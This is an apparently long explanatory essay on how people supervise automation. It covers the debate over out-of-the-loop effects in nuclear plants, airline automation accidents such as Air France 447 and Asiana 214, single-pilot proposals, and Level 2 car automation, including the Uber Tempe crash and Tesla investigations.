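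*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides from a talk, describes the research more fully. The experiment dated from 2002 and had been run by other researchers. Another experiment from the same year found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. However, most of its participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop, but a closer review did not find the expected loss of performance.

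### The reply from the effect's supporters

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. The first was that a valve had failed, but the computer system that helped the crews with their procedures had not. That system could well make a broken valve easier to deal with, so the experiment would not reveal what happens when the system itself fails.

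They also disputed the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection seems right, and it makes the experiment's most surprising result much less convincing. A similar objection applies to the meta-analysis, though, because it counted errors as a measure of awareness.

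Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that, with only eight crews, the experiment might also have missed a real difference in how crews handled the failure. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). By their calculation, the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, though that chance depends on the size of the effect.

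The fourth objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of a trade-off. The last was that the operators themselves reported more difficulty with the procedures and more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which is what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because the operators might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. That is possible, but the operators were experienced professionals describing their own work, and the performance measures were not sensitive enough to prove them wrong.

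In a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning maintained that designers of complex systems lack evidence for the effect. Wickens and colleagues, who defended the effect, had called its application to complex, real-world work an open question and asked for more experiments like the nuclear one. Both sides therefore agree that results from students cannot settle how professionals will behave, and they disagree mainly about what designers should assume in the meantime.

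### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson extended the objection about the broken valve, arguing that researchers had never properly defined the failures they were studying. A narrow definition covers only faults in the automation itself, while a very broad one covers every unwelcome surprise, so almost any accident can be made to fit the theory. They examined three aviation events that fit the narrow definition poorly and proposed a list of kinds of failure.

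Accidents described earlier show the problem with the narrow definition. MCAS and the autopilot that masked the Boeing 747's engine trouble in 1985 were both working as programmed. The nuclear experiment was similar. The computer had not broken down, but its automated procedure could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crew lost its help when they needed it.

Other researchers wanted to broaden the definition of failure further or ask a different question. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, placed failures within a system of people and machines. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that specialists in human performance should focus on how well a display shows the crew what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is working as designed. That advice is useful whichever definition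 is right. Measures of the degree of automation leave out the display, which may limit how well they predict recovery.

The definition matters for experiments too, because people may cope differently with different failures. It is obvious when an aid suddenly stops, but operators may not notice when it continues with a wrong diagnosis. In the life-support experiment, the degree of automation seemed to affect recovery when the aid stopped, but not when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Experiments on cars have mostly studied a few kinds of failure. Kanaan and Donmez sorted the failures in that research using Skraaning and Jamieson's list. They found many similar scenarios in which a driver had to take over, and only two studies of failures in which automation works as designed but in conditions it was not designed for, or with bad information from its sensors.

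## What the change did to airline pilots

Some airline accidents involved kinds of failure that experiments on cars have mostly neglected. The pilots were professionals whose work had shifted over several decades from operating the aircraft to supervising its automation.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

A long-range airliner in the late 1940s usually carried two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. It also had an autopilot. The American inventor Lawrence Sperry had demonstrated one in 1914, but early versions did little more than hold the aircraft steady on a heading, and the crew still had to work out where they were and where to go next.

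Airlines then removed the specialists one at a time. Better voice radio let pilots talk to controllers themselves, so they no longer needed a radio operator. Inertial navigation, which tracks an aircraft's position by measuring its accelerations, had replaced most navigators by the end of the 1970s. The flight engineer stayed longest, partly because pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that the new airliners then in development did not need a third crew member to be safe. Even Boeing's 747-400, a jumbo jet that entered service in 1989, needed only two pilots.

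Two computers took over much of the specialists' work, as Casner, Geven and colleagues explain in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Pilots enter a whole route into the flight management computer before departure, and it tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from point to point. An alerting system monitors the aircraft's equipment, identifies failures and recommends a response to many of them.

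The pilots' own tasks also changed. A flight director is advisory because it calculates the control movements needed to follow the route and displays them for the pilot to make. An autopilot makes those movements itself, and an autothrottle adjusts the engine power.

### A routine flight

On each flight, one pilot, the "pilot flying", controls the aircraft directly or through the autopilot. The other, the "pilot monitoring", usually handles the radio and checks the flying. The pilot flying normally takes off by hand and switches on the autopilot within a few minutes. After that, flying mostly means giving the autopilot new targets. When a controller assigns an altitude, one pilot dials it in, the other confirms the figure, and both check that the aircraft levels off there. During the cruise, they track fuel, weather and progress along the route. The pilot flying generally disconnects the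 autopilot on the final approach and lands by hand, although many airliners can land themselves in fog.

In a survey the New York Times reported in 2015, Boeing 777 pilots said they flew by hand for seven minutes on a typical flight, and Airbus pilots said about half that. Even when flying by hand, pilots are often following the flight director's guidance. Of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues questioned, 11 at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, and only two practised with both off.

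### Fewer deaths

Flying became far safer over the same decades. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated the risk that a passenger boarding an airliner anywhere in the world would be killed on the flight.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
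| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell about 39-fold. It kept falling while airlines replaced three-person crews with two pilots, so if losing the flight engineer did any harm, other improvements outweighed it. Automation can't account for the whole drop, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and crew training improved too.

Airbus's accident statistics give somewhat more direct evidence. They compare generations of airliners. In the latest generation, computers interpret the pilot's control movements and keep the aircraft within safe limits. These aircraft have had far fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the previous generation. Airbus has an interest in that result, and newer aircraft may fly for better-run airlines, but the difference is large.

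The crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed, had relied on automation they did not fully understand. Christopher Hart, acting chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said of the crash, "Automation has made aviation safer" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

### Mode confusion at Strasbourg and San Francisco

An automatic system with several modes can respond differently to the same command, so a pilot who is mistaken about the mode will misjudge what the aircraft is about to do. This error, called mode confusion, probably caused the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

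The A320's pilots set their descent with a single knob, which selected an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in another. The crew probably wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees, which at their speed would have meant losing 800 to 1,000 feet per minute. But the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft, which had no ground-proximity warning system, descended more than three times as fast as intended, in darkness and cloud, and hit a mountain. French investigators could not be certain of the mistake because nobody had mentioned the setting aloud, but Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed as four digits.

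On 6 July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain who was still training on the 777, with an instructor in the other seat. With the aircraft too high on the approach, the captain chose an autopilot mode that, given the altitude already set, made it start to climb. The captain then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a "hold" mode that left them there. According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, both pilots expected the autothrottle to prevent a dangerous loss of speed and looked elsewhere.

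The crew nearly corrected the error by accident. The captain called for the flight directors to be turned off. If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling the speed, but NTSB slides show that the two switches were never off together. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit, not described in the 777 manuals, of switching both off and then one back on.

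The aircraft passed through the correct glidepath at about 500 feet, sinking at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still idling. The instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the airspeed had dropped to 110 knots, 27 below the target. The crew applied full power too late to avoid the seawall. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), three of the 291 passengers died.

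The board blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, failing to monitor the speed and waiting too long to abandon the approach. It also listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, because Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described them inadequately. Mode confusion explains why nothing was controlling the speed, but not fully why two pilots failed to read a working speed display. That failure resembles what happened in the experiments where people with other tasks stopped checking a reliable machine.

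### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right seat, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the other copilot had 6,547.

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the A330's probes. Its computers could no longer determine its speed, so they disconnected the autopilot. They also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning a pilot's control inputs into movements of the aircraft. Under normal law, an A330 pilot can pull the stick fully back without causing a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an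 angle to produce enough lift. Alternate law lacks this protection.

| Time | What the aircraft did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic engine control. The left speed display fell from 275 knots to 60. | The copilot in the right seat took control and pulled the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | It began to climb, and the nose rose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. | The other copilot said they had lost the speeds, then asked several times for a descent. |
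| 2:10:36 | The left speed display recovered and showed 223 knots. | The pilot flying had lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning began. | The pilot flying chose maximum power and pulled the nose up again. |
| About 2:11:06 | The speed displays agreed at 185 knots. The climb ended near 38,000 feet. | The pilot flying kept pulling. |
| 2:11:42 | It was falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stopped. | The captain returned. |
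| About 2:12:17 | The stall warning started again. | The pilot flying pushed the nose down. |
| 2:14:17 | The ground-proximity warning sounded. | The copilots had both been moving their sticks. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings ended, with the nose 16 degrees up. | |

The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The aircraft had been flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and keeping the nose and engine power close to where they were would have kept it flying while the ice cleared. The crew could see the nose's angle and the altitude on their displays, and the pilot monitoring noticed the climb.

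Other information was missing or misleading. The aircraft was in cloud at night, so the pilots could not see the horizon. They had no display of the angle at which the wing was meeting the air, which would have shown the stall directly. The two sidesticks were not mechanically linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and came back, and at times they indicated that the pilots should raise the nose.

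The stall warning was the clearest evidence the crew had. It sounded for 54 seconds, yet the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Then it stopped because the stall had become so severe. The aircraft was falling almost flat, so its measured speed dropped below 60 knots, and the computers were designed to reject readings of the wing's angle at such low speeds. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who took the silence as a sign of improvement would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

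The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, traced the accident to the blocked probes and to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Airbus and Air France already knew about the probes' weakness, and work to replace them began two days before the crash. AVweb notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had considered the icing incidents and decided not to make replacement compulsory.

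The pilots also had little recent practice at flying by hand. In the previous six months the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Only about one of those hours would have been flown by hand, based on the 2015 survey's Airbus figure of three and a half minutes per flight. Almost none of that would have been at cruising altitude, where an aircraft responds more sharply to the controls. Neither copilot had trained for unreliable speed readings at that height.

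### Which skills fade

Bainbridge had predicted that people who only watched a machine would lose the ability to take over from it. Evidence from pilots suggests that some abilities last much better than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They had retained their physical control of the aircraft well if they had learned it thoroughly, but had forgotten much of the procedure.

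Casner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots, who watch automation do these tasks rather than giving them up altogether. They put 16 active 747 pilots in a full flight simulator and took away one automatic system at a time. A second pilot carried out instructions but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

The pilots' physical skills were mostly intact. Without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. They did worst when they steered by hand with the autothrottle still on. After abandoning an approach and climbing away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds this way, but only two of 32 when they flew entirely by hand. The researchers suspected that the pilots were overwhelmed at a busy moment. They also suspected, from similar errors during the arrival, that some pilots did not understand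 how the autothrottle behaved without the autopilot, as at San Francisco.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying. The researchers made them navigate by radio beacon instead of using the flight management computer. They also secretly disabled the alerts that normally identify instrument faults, then introduced three faults.

| Error | Pilots who made it (out of 16) |
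|---|---|
| Did not set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Missed the point for abandoning the approach by two miles or more | 7 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach | 6 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter away from the assigned altitude | 12 |
| Followed a faulty heading indicator off the assigned heading | 6 |
| Followed faulty speed readings until a stall warning | 15 |

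All but one of the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. Their errors came from losing track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. They nearly always noticed when an instrument behaved oddly, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with a working one.

The speed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. Fourteen pilots responded to the first stall warning by lowering the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Half the group solved the problem after at most two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who said they had practised handling confusing instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

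The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings (correlations of 0.56 and 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their skills depends on whether they follow along while the computer navigates or think about other things.

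That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so some of them may always have been weak navigators. Poor navigators may also daydream more for some other reason. The 1971 study tested people before and after, which makes the general pattern more convincing than the 747 results alone would. That pattern also means an airline can't restore every skill by letting pilots hand-fly a few approaches while the flight management computer does the navigating.

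### The 2013 review and the training that followed

Two months after the Asiana crash, the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) sent its conclusions to the FAA. This was the first comprehensive review of the subject since 1996. According to NBAA (2014), the American business aviation association, the 267-page report by 34 members contains 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The group studied accidents, incidents and normal flights, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations.

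It found that pilots still confused modes, and that some lacked the knowledge or skill to fly by hand, particularly when they had to take over unexpectedly. It also found that pilots frequently dealt with malfunctions and other risks before these became serious, and that the aviation system depended on this. Accident records leave out this work, and Hollnagel and Dekker criticise safety research generally for the same omission.

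The group also looked at how airlines told pilots to use automation. Several had taught a series of levels, from hand flying at the bottom to the fully coupled autopilot and flight management computer at the top. They abandoned this approach after some experience, because pilots can switch the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on and off separately, and the combinations can't be ranked in a single order. The Asiana captain had turned the autopilot off and left the autothrottle on. He could have known which level that was without knowing that the autothrottle was in hold. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

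In slides on the review, the FAA similarly concluded that an airline's policy should focus on managing the aircraft's flight path. An advisory committee, ACT ARC, developed this idea into *Recommendation 16-10*, and the FAA published nonbinding guidance on flight path management in 2022.

In November 2013, the FAA imposed a stricter rule, requiring American airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, fly slowly by hand and cope with the loss of reliable speed readings. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. The rule was mainly a response to a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, so the working group can't take credit for it, but it covers the failure that Air France 447's crew had faced without suitable practice.

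### Proposals to leave one pilot at the controls

Some manufacturers want to reduce the crew again, at least for part of a flight. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two fly. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported in February 2023 that Airbus and Dassault Aviation were seeking permission for one pilot to fly alone during cruise while the other slept. Some long flights could then carry only two pilots. EASA was considering allowing a limited version as early as 2027, and it opened a rulemaking task in December 2023.

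EASA also commissioned research, which Rutten, Zon and Roelen presented in their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025). The abbreviations stand for extended minimum-crew operations, with one pilot during the cruise, and single-pilot operations, with one pilot throughout. The researchers assumed that the lone pilot would fly for up to two and a half hours, and concluded that nobody could currently show this was as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

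One difficulty with leaving a pilot alone at the controls is detecting illness. In one simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice, and the researchers found no sensor that could match a colleague's judgement, especially when the illness was partial or subtle. A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulator session, the pilot flying chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion and corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through it together. Even healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

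The resting pilot may not be able to help right after being woken. People think less clearly just after waking, and this effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator trials, the woken pilot was supposed to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, and most participants found this rule hard to follow. The trials did not show that sleep inertia made crews perform worse, but few people took part. In the test with an engine fire, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

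Such a delay could outlast an entire emergency. The emergency on Air France 447 lasted four minutes and 23 seconds, far less than the waiting period in the trials. The captain returned 52 seconds after a copilot first called for help, and by then the aircraft was already falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The accident also shows that having more pilots is not enough by itself, since two were at the controls throughout and a third arrived before the end.

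The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to add, so the study mainly assessed what existing cockpits could support. It found no proof that one pilot is safe enough, but left open whether one pilot could be safe enough in a future cockpit. EASA has accepted that position and now plans to introduce new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots, and to reconsider smaller crews only if experience shows that the technology makes flying safer.

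Airbus acknowledged the findings and said it expected pilots to "remain at the heart of operations", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, called the study a "reality check" but warned that the motives for reducing crews had not gone away.

Federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) opposed the proposal in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. They argue that it is about saving money and solves no safety problem. They also point out that new pilots learn by sitting beside experienced ones for whole flights, which studying individual emergencies would not capture. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers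 do in selling aircraft. Whether the proposal would save money is also uncertain: Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer.

Pilot fatigue can be used to argue both for and against one-pilot cruising. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, describes a European Cockpit Association survey of about 7,200 pilots, and Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77% had experienced microsleeps, lapses of a few seconds, in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Supporters can argue that pilots need more chances to sleep in a proper bed. Opponents can reply that nobody is there to notice when a lone pilot nods off. Tired pilots may be more likely to answer a survey about fatigue, but even a much lower figure would matter if the lapses happened to someone flying alone.

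As of December 2026, large airliners still fly with at least two pilots, and EASA has no date for changing that. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced that the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) was joining the pilots' campaign because manufacturers were still pursuing flights with fewer. EASA is also preparing requirements for artificial intelligence in the cockpit, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In the United States, the FAA has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly some small business jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*.

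### Why drivers are in a different position

Pilots' mistakes with automation are a warning for drivers, but drivers would find it harder to match pilots' successes. Airlines select their pilots, and doctors examine them regularly. Pilots also train and are tested in a simulator, often every six months, and must qualify separately on each new type of aircraft. A driver may pass a test at 18, in a car with little or no automation, and never take another. The Asiana captain had an instructor in the next seat while learning to fly the 777, whereas someone who rents an unfamiliar car can switch on its automation within minutes of leaving the car park.

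A driver also has no trained colleague. A passenger may shout a warning, but usually hasn't been watching the speed or the state of the automation, and can't take over the pedals. Drivers therefore always lack the kind of cross-checks whose absence for two and a half hours worried EASA's researchers.

Pilots usually have more time than drivers as well. Some emergencies near the ground leave them only seconds, but at cruising altitude they have miles of air around them. On Air France 447, 46 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning. A car at 108 km/h covers nearly 1.4 kilometres in that time, and the car ahead may be only 60 metres away. A driver, unlike a pilot, can pull over and stop, but only with enough time to recognise the problem and somewhere safe to go.

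## Drivers who must watch a car that drives itself

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. Cameras find the lane markings, cameras or radar measure the distance to the car ahead, and a computer continually adjusts the steering, accelerator and brakes. More capable versions also change lanes, stop at traffic lights and turn at junctions. They are still Level 2 on the SAE scale if the driver has to watch the road throughout.

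A Level 2 driver can't rely on the car to give a warning before it makes a mistake. The driver has to notice the mistake and correct it, which requires knowing what the system handles badly. Many cruise control systems, for example, disregard some stationary objects, because braking for every roadside sign would make them unusable. A driver who doesn't know this may wait for the car to brake for a stopped fire engine.

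A better system needs fewer corrections, but each one is harder to make. If a car makes a dangerous error every 100 km, a driver who covers 15,000 km a year has to step in 150 times and stays wary. If it makes one every 10,000 km, the errors come about eight months apart, and people watch poorly for events that rare. The better car may still be safer. A driver who missed all of its errors would miss 1.5 a year, as many as a driver who caught 99% of the worse car's errors.

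### How a car checks its driver

The oldest method uses a sensor in the steering column that measures the twisting force on the wheel. A driver holding the wheel usually adds a little force, and if the sensor registers none for a set time, the car shows a reminder. The sensor can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and it can't distinguish a hand from a weight. In 2018 NHTSA told the maker of Autopilot Buddy, a clip-on weight, to stop selling it. In 2021 the magazine Consumer Reports used a weighted chain to make a Tesla drive around a test track with nobody in the driver's seat. Some carmakers instead use a wheel that senses touch, which is harder to fool with a weight, but a driver can hold either kind of wheel while reading a phone.

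Gaze cameras film the driver's face, usually in infrared so that they work at night, and software estimates where the driver is looking from the position of the head and pupils. If sunglasses or strong sunlight hide the eyes, some systems rely on the head alone, which may hardly move when the driver glances down at a phone. A camera also can't tell whether someone facing the road is thinking about it, so the 747 pilots whose minds wandered with the autopilot on might have passed such a check.

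If the driver doesn't respond to the first warning, the car typically adds a sound, then a vibration or a jab of the brakes. If that fails, some cars slow down, switch on the hazard lights and stop, often in their own lane. Many have a lockout, which prevents the driver from using the system for the rest of the trip or longer. A driver can avoid all this by responding to the first warning each time and then going back to the phone. The lockout may discourage that habit, but it comes too late to help with a hazard the driver has already missed.

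In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems, including driver monitoring, warnings and lockouts. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

Even a perfect sensor has to wait before it warns the driver, or it would go off at every glance at a mirror. At 108 km/h a car travels 150 metres in five seconds. In the earlier example of a car closing on a slower one, the driver had six seconds before a collision. If the driver looked away at the start of those six seconds and looked back only when a warning came five seconds later, one second would be left.

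### What drivers do while the car steers

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Each study compared partial automation with manual driving, on real roads or in a simulator. The table shows differences in units of the typical spread of scores. On this scale, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

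| Measure | Difference with partial automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | Almost none (0.04 lower) | 0.50 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 0.51 more | below 0.001 |
| Other activities, such as using a phone | 0.28 more | 0.017 |
| Other activities, simulators only | 0.76 more | below 0.001 |
| Other activities, real roads only | 0.11 more | 0.24 |

Supervising the car was about as much work as driving it, which fits Bainbridge's argument. But when the experimenters added a second task in both conditions, drivers rated manual driving as more demanding than supervising.

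The result for gaze is the most reliable. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias (journals favouring positive results) in the research on it. They also checked whether drivers were just looking at the instrument panel, which a supervisor has good reason to do, and found that drivers looked away from the road more even when those glances were excluded. The evidence on other activities is weaker because it comes mostly from three simulator samples and shows signs of publication bias.

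In many of the road studies, an experimenter sat in the car, which probably discouraged people from using their phones. Studies that record drivers for weeks or months avoid this problem. Vasta and Biondi list several such studies, whose results are mixed. Dunn and colleagues (2021) found that drivers in a group of 30 were more likely to do something that occupied their eyes or hands when the automation was on, but found no such difference in a second group of 120. Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With automation on, they spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to browse on a phone, although their glances were not longer on average. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed ten drivers for four weeks. These drivers handled their phones more with automation on, but only in the second part of the study.

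These results suggest that drivers start to look elsewhere as they get used to the system, though the groups are small. A month-long IIHS study published in 2024 shows how they may learn to do this. Fourteen people drove a Tesla about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. They learned to respond by nudging the steering wheel, usually within about three seconds, which stopped the warning from escalating but didn't require them to watch the road.

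### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

If drivers look away more when they use partial automation, its steering and spacing must prevent enough crashes to make up for it. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, checked for this benefit in crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that collision warnings and emergency braking already prevented. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation a convenience feature and compared it to heated seats.

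The finding has limits. Crash records and insurance claims don't generally show whether the driver had the system switched on. Drivers mostly used these systems on motorways, where crashes are rare per kilometre, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The cars were built in the 2010s, and newer systems are more capable. But the same kind of evidence easily showed the benefit of emergency braking.

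### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system built by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the makers of the partial automation sold in cars, Uber designed its system to drive a mapped route by itself. But the operator in the driver's seat still had to watch the road and step in when necessary, as a Level 2 driver does. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

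| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still, then that it would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Switched between the same two predictions |
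| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still, then that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Could no longer steer around it; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, at a distance of about 350 feet (107 metres), but the software failed to predict where she was going. It used an object's past positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered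 people crossing mid-block.

Because Uber feared false alarms, the software did not brake hard. If avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator. During that second, it could confirm the hazard and the operator could act. It would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

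When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. It hit her at 39 mph. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

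Uber had therefore left emergencies to the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. According to the NTSB, the operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The last glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the sensors detected Herzberg, and ended one second before impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down.

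This operator had trained for three weeks and had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber filmed the driver's seat but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had recently cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber later restored the second operator, monitored attention in real time and left Volvo's braking on.

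Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Tesla: investigations and crash reports

Tesla has sold two Level 2 systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on motorways, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too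 weak for a system that did so much of the driving.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot's steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Crashes continued, and in 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update worked. One of its concerns was that drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. Tesla has also faced lawsuits, including the Benavides case, in which a Florida jury held it partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash.

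NHTSA is now investigating FSD as well. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) describes an inquiry into 3.2 million cars that followed crashes in which FSD did not alert drivers to take control in fog or other poor visibility. NHTSA has moved this inquiry to the stage that can lead to a recall. Another inquiry concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using FSD.

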